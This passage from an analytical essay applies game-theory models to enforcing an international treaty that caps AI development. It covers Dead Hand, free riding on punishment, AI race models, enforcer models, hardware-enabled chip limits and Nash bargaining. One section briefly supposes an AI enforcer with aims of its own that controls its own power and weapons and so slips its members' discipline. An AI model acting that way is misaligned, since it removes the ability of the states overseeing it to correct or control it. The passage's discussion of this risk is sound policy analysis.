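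The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often called a doomsday machine or "Dead Hand". Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and engineers, whose accounts differ. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* says that it went on duty in 1985 in a bunker under the Ural Mountains. Sensors looked for the ground shocks, light and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If an attack had destroyed the leadership, Perimeter could launch command missiles that would fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles.

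How much the system could do without people is less certain. Beudot says three duty officers staffed the bunker. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, says the designers originally planned a fully automatic system with little or no human involvement. Nicholas Thompson's 2009 *Wired* report, which drew on interviews with people who had worked on Soviet command systems, describes a more limited system that leaders had to switch on in a crisis. In his account, if Perimeter then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the military command, it passed launch authority to the officers in the bunker, who made the final decision.

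Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, also gave it a purpose quite unlike that of Kahn's machine. According to HFUnderground, he described it as a buffer against hasty decisions based on unverified information. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and he was killed. A treaty could use automation in the same way. If software guarantees a later penalty, a government can take weeks to check the evidence without looking weak.

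The Soviet government told the public nothing about Perimeter. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from *Dr. Strangelove*, a film in which the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but not yet announced it. A secret threat cannot deter anyone, but secrecy did not defeat Perimeter's purpose if the system was mainly meant to keep Soviet leaders calm. A treaty's penalties are meant to deter, so its members would have to publish at least what triggers them.

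### Leaving the punishment to others

When a treaty has more than two members, a state can want a violation punished and still hope that another state will do it. The case for separate systems depended on all four being far less likely to fail together than a single system is to fail alone. That is true of technical failures, but not if governments choose whether to keep their systems switched on.

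Suppose each of the other members gains 2 if anyone punishes B, and whoever punishes B loses 0.5. If one state is certain to act, the rest do best by staying out. If they have no way to agree on who acts, there is an equilibrium in which each holds back at random, just often enough that acting and waiting are equally good. For any given state, this requires a 25 percent chance (0.5/2) that all the others hold back. With two potential punishers, each holds back 25 percent of the time and B goes unpunished 6 percent of the time. With four, each holds back 63 percent of the time and B goes unpunished 16 percent of the time. With ten, B goes unpunished 21 percent of the time.

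The members can avoid this by naming the punisher in advance, taking turns, or agreeing that all their systems will act together. Automation then helps keep a state from backing out at the last minute, but a government can still back out earlier, for instance by setting its detector to rarely report violations by an important customer.

Even members that coordinate perfectly may decide together not to punish a violator. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) extended Farrell and Maskin's test to treaties with many members. In its model, a state that violates gets b for every state that complies. A state that complies gets d for every complying state, itself included, and loses c. A violator is punished by having to comply while all the others violate. Full cooperation survives renegotiation only if the treaty has no more than (b + c)/d members.

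With b and d at 3 and c at 4, the limit is two states. If we add 1 to every payoff, the two-state version matches the running example, except that the reward for cheating alone is 4 instead of 5. The victim gets 4 during the penance and would get 3 by forgiving, so it punishes. If a third state joins, each of the two punishers still gets 4 during the penance, but would get 6 by forgiving because all three states would be complying. Both therefore forgive, and any member can cheat knowing that the others will forgive it.

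Barrett's limit can be much higher. With b and d at 1 and c at 149, full cooperation can hold among 150 countries, but each country then bears a cost of 149 per period for a net gain of only 1. In his model, large groups can sustain full cooperation only when it achieves little, which is discouraging for a treaty meant to prevent a ruinous race.

The result depends on the kind of good the treaty provides. Barrett assumed that nobody can exclude a violator from the benefits of other states' restraint, as with protection of the ozone layer, so the others can punish only by giving up their own restraint. A chip embargo, however, hurts the violator while the other states keep to the cap. Barrett noted that the Montreal Protocol on ozone used trade sanctions to discourage countries from staying outside, whereas the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such mechanism. An AI treaty would work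 better if states punished violations through trade rather than by suspending their own limits, although each supplier would still be tempted to avoid the embargo's costs by leaving it to the others.

### Punishment by peers and by an institution

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, compared peer and institutional punishment in a model of an AI race. Two developers compete over about 100 rounds. Each round, they split a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. Safety precautions cost 1 per round. A developer that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

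If that risk is 50 percent, two safe developers earn an average of 51 each per round. If only one cuts corners, it earns about 76 and its safe rival 0.6. If both do, they earn about 38 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Once the risk passes about 67 percent, a developer with a safe rival earns more by being safe too, but one whose rival cuts corners still earns more by cutting corners. Safety needs enforcing when the risk is between roughly 33 and 78 percent, because both developers would do better if both were safe, yet developers who copy whatever earns more tend to end up cutting corners. Above 78 percent, safety spreads without enforcement. Below 33 percent, the developers earn more in total when both cut corners.

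Before the race, the developers can promise each other to be safe. The promise binds only if both make it. Han and colleagues studied five strategies:

| Strategy | Promises safety? | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Keeps a mutual promise but never punishes |
| PS | Yes | Keeps a mutual promise and punishes a partner who breaks it |
| AU-in | Yes | Promises safety and always cuts corners |
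| AS-out | No | Takes precautions anyway |
| AU-out | No | Cuts corners openly |

AS-in and PS both do less than they should when they have no agreement. AS-in free rides on punishment because it does not help punish cheaters but benefits when PS restrains them.

Punishment slows a cheating developer down, in the main case from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5. With peer punishment, the developer who punishes also slows down. With institutional punishment, an outside body such as the European Union or the United Nations punishes instead, so the model drops PS, the strategy in which developers punish cheats themselves. Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more and occasionally switch at random, and measured how much of the time each strategy prevailed.

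Peer punishment worked best when the punisher lost only 0.3 in speed. When punisher and cheat both lost 1, some developers who made false promises survived. If developers could make promises, those who openly took risks prevailed at low risk, PS prevailed in the lower part of the range where safety needs enforcing, and careful developers who made no promises prevailed at higher risks. Punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not they had made a promise, made developers too cautious at low risk. Institutional punishment of broken promises gave much the same results, and halving its force made it less effective where safety needed enforcing.

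This is good evidence that punishment works better when the punisher loses little by carrying it out. It is little evidence on whether an institution is better than peers at carrying out punishment, because the institution in the model loses nothing by punishing and always punishes. The warning about over-regulation also applies poorly to a treaty on dangerous AI. In the model, a risk-taker loses its winnings in a disaster but bystanders are unharmed, so risk-taking maximizes only the developers' combined winnings. The model also exempts developers that make no promise from punishment, which is reasonable for ordinary products but would let a state avoid a treaty's penalties by not signing it.

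Governments also differ from 100 developers imitating one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that such models depend heavily on how quickly agents copy successful behavior, and that researchers have yet to establish which of the models' concepts suit AI systems. For two great powers that expect to face each other for decades, the repeated game is probably the better guide.

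Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, gave the institution a limited budget. In their model, two firms choose between a profitable new technology and a conventional one, and both gain if they choose different ones. The firms can agree in advance to do so, with the more profitable firm compensating the other. The institution spends part of its budget rewarding firms for joining the agreement. It spends the rest either rewarding firms that keep the agreement or punishing firms that break it.

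Rewards usually produced more coordination than punishment, especially when the new technology was only modestly better, where they led by up to about 31 percentage points. When the new technology was far more profitable, punishment often did slightly better, by up to about 7 points. With the modestly better technology, punishment worked best when the institution spent about 60 percent of its budget on rewarding participation, while rewards worked well across a wide range of budget splits.

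This supports offering states something for joining a treaty, such as access to chips or shared safety research. But rewards for compliance cost money every year that the treaty works, whereas the enforcer never has to pay to impose a penalty that deters everyone. The model also assumes that the institution spends its budget exactly as designed, so it again doesn't explain why an enforcer would carry out a punishment that leaves it worse off.

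### An enforcer with reasons of its own

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, centered their model on whether an enforcer would carry out a threatened punishment. A group of k producers and one enforcer meets every period, and each member sees everything the others do. Each producer chooses an effort x, which lowers the producer's own payoff by x and raises every other member's payoff, including the enforcer's, by f(x). This benefit rises with x, but ever more slowly. The enforcer then chooses a level of punishment y for each producer, which lowers the enforcer's payoff by y and the producer's by g(y).

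The function g, the enforcement technology, measures how much harm the enforcer can do for a given amount of resources and risk, including those involved in investigating and catching the offender. In any single period, the producers do best by making no effort and the enforcer does best by not punishing, so they need the prospect of later periods to give them a reason to do otherwise.

Without an enforcer, a group of k + 1 producers can only threaten to stop cooperating forever after someone shirks. The most effort this threat can sustain solves

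x = δk f(x).

A producer who shirks forever saves x in every period and, from the next period on, loses the benefits from the k others.

With an enforcer, the group can do something else. If a producer shirks, the enforcer punishes that producer at once, and in the next period everyone returns to normal. If the enforcer fails to punish, all the producers stop making an effort forever. The highest effort and punishment that this arrangement can sustain solve two equations together:

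x = g(y) and y = [δ/(1 − δ)] × k f(x).

The first makes the punishment equal to what a producer saves by shirking. The second limits what the enforcer will spend on punishing to the value of everything it would receive from the k producers in all later periods. The arrangement is powerful because the enforcer weighs a one-time expense against benefits that continue permanently.

The enforcer benefits from the same cooperation that the other producers could withdraw to punish an offender. If they cut their effort so that the offender loses one unit of benefit, the enforcer also loses one unit and will spend one unit less on punishment. This reduces the harm to the offender by g′(y), the harm done by the last unit spent. When g′(y) is above 1, withdrawing cooperation therefore weakens the total punishment. In the best equilibrium, the enforcer then punishes ordinary violations alone, and the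 community threatens to stop cooperating only to discipline the enforcer. When g′(y) is below 1, the group does better to use both punishments.

Suppose there are four producers and one enforcer, f(x) is the square root of x, and each unit the enforcer spends does a fixed amount of harm. The best effort level for the whole group is 4. The example uses a discount factor of 0.3 because at 0.9, producers could sustain more effort than the group would want even without an enforcer. The last column adds a period in which the offender makes a full effort and the other producers make none, like penance in a treaty.

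| Harm done per unit the enforcer spends | Effort with enforcer punishment only | Effort with enforcer punishment and withdrawn cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 1.1 | 3.56 | 3.22 |

Five producers can sustain an effort of 1.44 without an enforcer, so they should not appoint one if punishing is very inefficient. When the efficiency of punishment is 0.5, an enforcer helps, but only if the producers also withdraw cooperation. When it is above 1, they should leave ordinary violations to the enforcer.

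Acemoglu and Wolitzky also explain why the enforcer should punish each offense only once. If it spread the punishment over several periods, the offender would be less willing to return to work in the meantime, and a producer who always shirked would suffer less in total. The results also hold for large groups whose members meet at random, and partly for groups whose members see only some of what happens. Enforcers could also punish one another, or answer to superiors, with only those at the top depending on the community's trust.

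### What changes with great powers and an AI

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an enforcer that can watch many dealings at once has, in effect, a better enforcement technology, which is a good argument for a shared enforcer. An AI that reads the power meters of every declared data center would be such an enforcer, and it could make investigation easy.

Beyond the work of investigating, the punishment itself can harm the members. Withholding chips from a small importer might lose the members 0.1 for every 0.5 that the offender loses. Disabling a data center in China or the United States could provoke retaliation that does more harm than the original punishment. The model uses a single function g for all producers, whereas a treaty enforcer would be efficient against weak members and inefficient against strong ones. By the model's logic, the enforcer could punish small members on its own but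 would need the other states to withdraw cooperation from a great power, which supporters of a shared enforcer hope to avoid.

The model also separates production from punishment, since producers cannot punish one another and the enforcer produces nothing. Great powers would keep some ability to do both, at least until they had handed over all their weapons. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that the best arrangement is more complicated when everyone can both cooperate and punish.

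In the model, the enforcer punishes because it wants the producers' future effort. An AI enforcer may not benefit from the treaty or be harmed by carrying out a punishment. It punishes if its builders succeeded in making it do so, and the members would have to inspect and test it to establish that. Punishment burdens the governments that supply the AI's computers and absorb any retaliation, so they may want to call it off.

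If the AI did have aims of its own, the members might have less power to discipline it than the producers have over their enforcer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that the producers' threat to stop cooperating can also deter the enforcer from robbing them, provided that they can see a robbery as clearly as a failure to punish. But that enforcer depends on what the producers freely give it, while an AI that controlled its own power supply and weapons would depend on the members for much less.

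The threat to discipline the enforcer also has the weakness that Farrell and Maskin found in permanent punishment. After the enforcer fails, everybody would be better off if the producers kept cooperating. States would probably try to repair or replace a faulty AI and keep the treaty, which is sensible but removes the threat meant to control the AI. If the treaty has only a few members, they may not even agree that the enforcer has failed. For example, if it overlooked violations by the United States, China would want to shut it down but the United States would not.

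## Whether punishment deters when one violation could decide the contest

Every threat considered so far depends on the victim still being able to carry it out in the next period. A state that falls far enough behind in AI may not be able to. Suppose B secretly trains a model that can disable A's weapons, or one that speeds up B's research so much that A never catches up. A might detect the violation at once and want to punish it, but have nothing left that could hurt B.

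Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who said that conditions are best for cooperation when a state would lose little if others cheated on it but would lose a lot in the long run if cooperation collapsed. Lipson thought trade met these conditions more often than security did. A treaty on AI might meet only the second condition, because a state could lose everything if another cheated once.

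Average payoffs per period, found by multiplying a total by 1 − δ, show how much this matters. At a discount factor of 0.9, compliance averages 3. An ordinary violation, punished after one period by the collapse of the cap, averages 1.4. Now suppose that a violation wins the whole contest with probability q, and that victory is worth V in every period, starting at once. If the violation doesn't win, the cap collapses as before. Compliance is at least as good as violating when

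q × V + (1 − q) × 1.4 ≤ 3, and so q ≤ 1.6/(V − 1.4).

If victory is worth 5 a period, the treaty holds if q is at most about 0.44. If victory is worth 10, the limit falls to about 0.19. A government that sees a one-in-five chance of permanent dominance would then cheat, even if it were certain to be punished whenever it failed.

Harsher punishment helps only a little, because it affects only the violations that fail to decide the contest. For a victory worth 10, cutting the punished payoff from 1 to 0 raises the limit on how likely a violation can be to succeed before deterrence fails from 0.19 to 0.26. Greater patience helps even less. If the punished payoff stays at 1, the limit cannot rise above 2/(V − 1), where V is the value of victory, however much the states value the future. For the same victory, that is 0.22. The folk theorem's result that patient states can sustain cooperation therefore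 fails once a violation is likely enough to be decisive.

### When patience makes cheating more attractive

Patience can even weaken deterrence when a bid for victory brings a large initial loss. Suppose a bid lowers B's payoff by 10 once, has a one-in-four chance of success, and yields 10 a period if it succeeds. At a discount factor of 0.9, the bid gives B an average payoff of 2.55, so B complies. At 0.99 the average is 3.18, so B cheats. A more patient government gives the one-time loss less weight relative to the lasting gain from victory.

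Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, found this effect in a full model of conflict. In each period, two countries choose how heavily to arm, then either divide a resource by agreement or fight over it. Sometimes the winner of a fight can permanently eliminate the loser, at a cost. If elimination were never possible and fighting destroyed nothing, the countries could sustain unarmed peace at any discount factor of at least two-thirds. When elimination is sometimes possible, very patient countries cannot avoid war. They cooperate until the chance arrives, then arm heavily and fight, after which the survivor has no rival and stays unarmed. As the discount factor approaches 1, each country's expected payoff approaches half of what it would get from lasting unarmed peace.

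Caro-Burnett and colleagues assumed that diplomacy always finds the best outcome the countries can sustain, so better negotiators would not prevent this war. The prospect of a decisive opportunity can also do damage before the opportunity arrives, because countries that need some arms to keep the peace in ordinary periods need more when such opportunities are more likely. A widespread belief that an AI breakthrough is coming could weaken a treaty in the same way.

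Cooperation has better prospects if the loser eventually recovers. Caro-Burnett and colleagues found that when elimination is temporary, cooperation can last even among very patient countries, because the loser can contest the resource again. How long a lead in AI would last therefore matters as much as its size.

Other models also find that valuing the future can make conflict worse. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found that conflict wastes more when the parties value the future more and when their resources can grow faster. The growth finding is discouraging for AI, which many expect to speed up growth. In Tingley's model, a side that expects to lose bargaining power has a stronger reason to fight before the shift the more it values the future. A could therefore attack because it fears that B will violate the treaty, even if B hasn't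 yet done so.

These models probably overstate the temptation to cheat on an AI treaty. In the model of Caro-Burnett and colleagues, both countries know when a chance to eliminate a rival arises. But a government planning a secret training run would seldom know whether the resulting AI system would decide the contest, or whether the government could control it.

### How long the victim has to respond

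The victim may have months to act before a violation becomes decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modeled a mutual pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, most of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. This benefit fades as the follower catches up, so one that starts cheating on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to draw level. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, which makes secret research faster. A follower that complied for a year before cheating would need only 8.61 months, and one that complied for two years would need 5.74.

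A shorter window requires closer monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, before the cost of monitoring, 3.2 from a breakout that goes unanswered, and 1 from an open race. With a 12-month window, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time to deter cheating. After 18.9 months of the pause, the window falls below 6.89 months, and deterrence costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

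A 32 percent chance of detection may deter a calculating government, but a cheater would still succeed 68 percent of the time, which would do little to reassure a rival whose survival was at stake. By Gan's formula, limiting a cheater's chance of success to 10 percent over 12 months would take about six times as much monitoring, well over three times the most the countries would be willing to pay for.

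The exact dates deserve little weight because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and assumed that overtaking the paused leader is decisive on its own. In the same model, a leader that restarts on schedule after three years still builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field before the cheater does. If only reaching that level first matters, the cheater has gained nothing decisive. The shrinking window is a more reliable result, and it suggests that a treaty should limit the total number of chips as well as the size of training runs.

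A state could also try to gain a lead legally, by withdrawing from the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a notice period long enough for the leading members to stay ahead of an outsider that has just acquired the chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. It notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about 4 months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further, requiring a departing state to give up its large chip clusters under supervision over a 12-month period and allowing other states to act against it afterwards if it pursues superintelligence. A government that intends to race is unlikely to hand over its chips, but its refusal would warn the others while they could still respond.

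### Retaliation that outlasts a defeat

A retaliation pact can deter a decisive violation only if some of A's means of punishment would still work after B had won. Let s be the chance that they would, and suppose that using them would then reduce B's average payoff to 1.4, the same as for a failed violation. B's chance of keeping its victory is q × (1 − s), which has to stay within the limits of 0.44 and 0.19.

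| Chance that the violation wins | Survival chance needed if victory is worth 5 | Survival chance needed if victory is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 26% |
| 50% | 11% | 63% |
| 75% | 41% | 75% |
| 100% | 56% | 81% |

Cyberattacks would probably be the first threat to fail, since a state with much better AI could use it to defend its networks. A chip embargo works only while the violator needs foreign chips. Nuclear weapons are harder to neutralize, though few governments would believe a nuclear threat over a breach of a computing cap.

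Even nuclear forces might not deter a state with a large enough lead in AI. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss the possibility that AI will produce much better missile defenses or new ways to destroy an opponent's weapons in a first strike. States could promise not to develop such technologies, and an earlier treaty did restrict missile defense. But to check for unforeseen threats, inspectors would have to watch a country's entire research system. By the time such a threat appeared, the lagging state would be too weak to bargain well. Aarne and Petrie think it might therefore use its military and economic power earlier, to demand a limit on the AI lead itself.

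States in a retaliation pact would also have to stay armed. In Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), states can limit their military competition only to the point where attacking would become attractive. Caro-Burnett and colleagues likewise found cases in which countries can do without arms while they cannot eliminate one another, but need arms to avoid war once they can.

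Divided enforcement relies on the same national forces and adds the time the common body needs to reach a finding. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows only days for explanations and inspections, compared with the months in Gan's model. The greater dangers are therefore that nobody notices the violation, or that the judges deadlock after somebody does.

### An enforcer that has to outgrow its members

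A shared enforcer has to remain stronger than any cheating member for as long as the cheating might go unnoticed. Computing power is a rough measure of that strength. Suppose a cheater's computing power doubles every six months, the growth rate in Gan's example, and inspectors take a year to discover the cheating. An enforcer that doesn't grow during that year needs more than four times the cheater's original computing power to stay ahead.

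Leskelä's arbitrator would also need to keep growing, although it only verifies promises. It could collect resources from the AIs it examines for as long as they found it useful. Leskelä doubts that any particular margin of superiority over those AIs would guarantee that it understood them, since no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its neural connections. An enforcer that punishes would also need superior force.

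This advantage would take a large share of the members' resources. An enforcer with four times the computing power of any one member would hold two-thirds of the total if there were two equal members, and 44 percent if there were five. Whoever captured such an enforcer would gain the decisive lead the treaty was supposed to prevent.

The members of a treaty that caps AI also have to decide whether the cap applies to the enforcer. If the enforcer is exempt, its builders will develop the systems that the treaty forbids, with the same risk of losing control of them. If it obeys the cap, a member that secretly breaks the cap may overtake it. The members could reduce the risk of being overtaken by giving the enforcer control over something that cheaters need. If AI chips stopped working without a license that the enforcer renewed every month, the enforcer could cut off a cheater even if the cheater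 had a more intelligent AI, as long as nobody could bypass the license.

### Limits built into the chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed way to build such controls. A secure processor sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that could use these processors. In a verification-based agreement, the processors report what the chips are doing, and states retaliate by other means if someone cheats. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as training runs above a certain size.

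Aarne and Petrie expected the verification-based agreement to be more stable in most cases, because it gives the first state to defect a smaller lead. If B breaks that agreement, A can abandon it too and use its own chips freely. But if the chips themselves enforce the rules and B secretly finds a way around them, A's chips stay restricted until A finds a way around the rules too. B might refuse to sign the software update that would release A's chips. An emergency release would protect A, but a government that wanted to race could falsely declare an emergency.

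Their model sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Let U be the value of winning, k the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. States keep the agreement when

U × (1 − k) × w < 1.

If U is 1.5 and k is 10 percent, w, the first defector's chance of winning, has to stay below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie thought quick detection could keep it close to one-half.

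The result depends heavily on the value of winning. In the running example, a victory worth 10 is 3.3 times as good as compliance (U = 3.3). At that value, even a defector with no head start would be tempted unless the chance of catastrophe were above 40 percent. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. Treating both outcomes as equally bad therefore makes agreements look more stable than they are.

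Aarne and Petrie make an exception for violations that could decide the contest within hours. Retaliation would come too late no matter how quickly inspectors raised the alarm, so chips that prevent the violation would be safer. They did not consider such a rapid victory plausible when they wrote in 2025.

Punishment comes after a violation and depends on the victim's remaining strength and willingness to act. A chip that blocks forbidden training runs depends on neither, and it still blocks them if someone smuggles it abroad. A government that leaves the treaty cannot remove the restrictions on its existing chips by itself, because changing the rules requires signatures from all or most of the members. It would have to make new chips without the restrictions, which would give the other members time to react.

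Chips that enforce the cap cannot entirely replace punishment, because a state that can try to bypass them without consequence has little reason not to. Suppose the chips stop four out of five attempts, an attempt that gets past them wins with probability 0.6, and victory is worth 5 a period. If blocked attempts go unpunished, trying averages 3.11, slightly more than the 3 from complying. If the chips also report blocked attempts and the cap then collapses, trying averages only 1.67. A treaty should therefore combine chips that make violations less likely to succeed with punishment for blocked attempts.

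The chips would also have to be trustworthy. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely testing about one in a thousand finished devices, which would give a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. This testing would help against a large secret training run, but a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Scher and Thiergart judged that most verification methods still needed years of research, but they thought one version of flexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years, then added to existing chips.

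### How the conditions for restraint may be changing

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI later. He considers four of them reversible, including states' refusal to accept verification and a lack of credible enforcement. He argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be willing to enforce restraint on others. He considers five other developments almost impossible to reverse, including progress in algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

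Even when leaders are willing to punish a violation, punishment may no longer undo what the violator gained. Barnett points out that nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. The largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Even a violator that gave up every copy could not prove it, so its rivals would have to assume it still had one. In the model of Caro-Burnett and colleagues, the victim's eventual recovery gave countries more room to cooperate. That recovery is harder to count on if the violator may still have a copy.

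Violations are also much easier to stop before training ends. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, while a few are enough to run the finished model. Training may also become easier to hide. He cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A secret cluster a hundredth of today's size could therefore do the same job after about four years at the slow rate, or just over a year at the fast rate. A treaty that limits computing power would therefore also need to restrict some research or keep lowering its limit.

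Some conditions still favor enforcement. Barnett notes that a few factories make almost all advanced AI chips and relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power. He recommends that governments track chips and keep production concentrated now, before they decide whether to restrain AI. His employer, MIRI, already supports a halt, but these measures would also help a government that wanted only a modest cap. Barnett admits that nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. Inspectors therefore could not save their fastest response for decisive violations and would have to stop any large forbidden training run before it finished.

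## Who gains leverage

A state's leverage in a negotiation depends on what would happen if the negotiation failed. The less the state would suffer, the better the terms it can hold out for. An enforcement system changes how much each side would suffer, so it affects how the members divide the benefits of a treaty as well as whether they keep it.

### How threats divide a surplus

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), the mathematician John Nash extended his earlier theory of bargaining to cases in which the parties can threaten each other. Each party first chooses what it will do if the talks fail. The parties then choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains, each measured against what that party would get if the talks failed.

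Suppose a treaty creates a surplus of 10 for A and B to divide. If the talks fail, A loses 2 and B loses 6. With a as A's share and b as B's, Nash's rule maximizes

(a + 2) × (b + 6), where a + b = 10.

The product is largest when the two factors are equal, so A gets 7 and B gets 3. Each is then 9 better off than if the talks had failed. More generally, A's share is

5 + (B's loss − A's loss)/2.

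How the states split the surplus depends only on the difference between their losses from failure. If each would lose 50, they would split it evenly, just as they would if neither lost anything. A threat therefore improves a state's terms whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than it would hurt the state making it.

In this example, the losses come from threats the two states have chosen. If A stopped selling chips, A would lose 0.5 and B would lose 5.5. If B stopped selling minerals, B would lose 0.5 and A would lose 1.5. The table gives A's share first and B's second.

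| | B makes no threat | B threatens a mineral embargo |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes no threat** | 5, 5 | 4.5, 5.5 |
| **A threatens a chip embargo** | 7.5, 2.5 | 7, 3 |

Each state does better by making its threat, whatever the other does. The states reach an agreement, so neither embargo begins, but the threat of a chip embargo still moves 2.5 of the surplus from B to A.

Nash assumed that the parties would carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, reached the same division in a long relationship where rational players are free to back down. In each period, both players choose an action and a demand, and they can sign a binding contract for the rest of the game. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan. A rational player can then secure almost the whole Nash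 share by imitating a stubborn one, demanding that share in every period and carrying out its threat until the other side gives in. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, write that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated play than in Nash's original game.

The result depends on binding contracts. Without them, the folk theorem applies and many divisions can last. So in a retaliation pact, A's strength gives it an advantage but doesn't fix its share at 7. A shared enforcer would make contracts binding, so negotiations to create one might reward threats more reliably than ordinary diplomacy does.

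### Why the stronger state might refuse to join

Suppose A and B replace their embargoes with a shared enforcer that would impose a loss of 4 on each if they failed to agree. Each then gets 5, which is 2 more than B got in the earlier bargain and 2 less than A got, so A will stay out unless somebody pays it or gives it more control.

The enforcer might save enough money for both states to accept it. If lower military spending raises the surplus to 11, an even split gives each state 5.5. A needs another 1.5 to match the 7 it could get without the enforcer, and B would pay up to 2.5 to avoid falling back to 3. A deal is therefore possible, but A would get most of the surplus because its old threats still determine the least it will accept. Without a payment from B, the surplus would have to reach 14 before A was willing to join.

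Paying in installments creates another commitment problem, because B could stop once A had disarmed. The enforcer could collect the money, or B could pay in advance. A might prefer a larger vote to either, because it could use the vote to protect its interests in disputes that nobody foresaw. Forethought thinks a project to build artificial general intelligence, governed democratically by all countries, is unlikely to be feasible because the United States would have to give up so much power. Weighting votes by size would make a joint project easier for the United States to accept. If each country had one vote, around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

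An enforcer that applies the same penalties to both states may not remove A's advantage. A makes its own chips, so a month without foreign chips would hurt B far more. If the treaty prescribes the same month-long cutoff for every violator, A keeps much of its old leverage and can describe the penalty as fair. To make the losses equal, negotiators would have to set different penalties for different states, and a government would find it hard to explain to its voters why it had accepted the harsher-looking one.

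### Antigua's right to retaliate

A retaliation pact does not remove differences in leverage between its members. Members may have the same legal right to punish, but that right is of little use to a state that has nothing its opponent needs.

Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean country, has spent more than two decades in this position. In 2003 it brought a case at the WTO against American restrictions on foreign gambling websites and won. Arbitrators ruled in December 2007 that the restrictions were costing it $21 million a year and that it could ask to suspend American intellectual property rights up to that amount, according to IP-Watch's *Antigua Questions Efficacy Of WTO Dispute System Over IP-Related Case* (2014).

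InformationWeek's *Antigua Wins Another Round In Online Gambling Fight With U.S* reported that Antigua chose to retaliate through intellectual property, and that the arbitrators agreed because it had no effective way to retaliate in services. If Antigua shut out American banks or insurers, its own residents would probably suffer more than the United States would. In Nash's model, such a threat worsens the terms of the state that makes it. Letting Antiguans copy American films and software would do Antigua less direct harm. But even at the full $21 million, the retaliation would cost the United States about seven cents per person a year, though the same sum was about 2 percent of Antigua's economy.

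Antigua asked the WTO for permission to retaliate in January 2013 but had still not used it in June 2014. IP-Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014) describes how American interests portrayed Antigua as a pirate nation, although the WTO had authorized the retaliation. By January 2025, Antigua's government thought a settlement might take "another generation", according to Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025). The dispute was still unsettled when Wilkinson wrote *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* in August 2026. That headline is slightly imprecise, because nobody had ordered the United States to pay. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) pointed out in its statement on the award that the WTO does not impose fines.

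Automation would not have solved Antigua's problem. Software could have suspended American copyrights on the day Antigua received permission, but the United States would still have lost seven cents per person, and it could have responded with measures far more painful to Antigua. Making a small penalty faster and more certain makes it more effective only if the penalty is larger than what the violator gains.

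The difference in power also affected the evidence. The WTO arbitrators wanted to know how much Antigua's gambling companies earned, but Antigua would not disclose their accounts, mainly because the United States had previously based criminal complaints on public companies' filings. The United States then argued that the arbitrators could hold the missing accounts against Antigua. The arbitrators thought the accounts would have helped, and they found Antigua's first revenue estimates out of line with all historical standards. A weak member of an AI treaty might likewise withhold its best evidence because the accused state could use that evidence to find and punish an informant.

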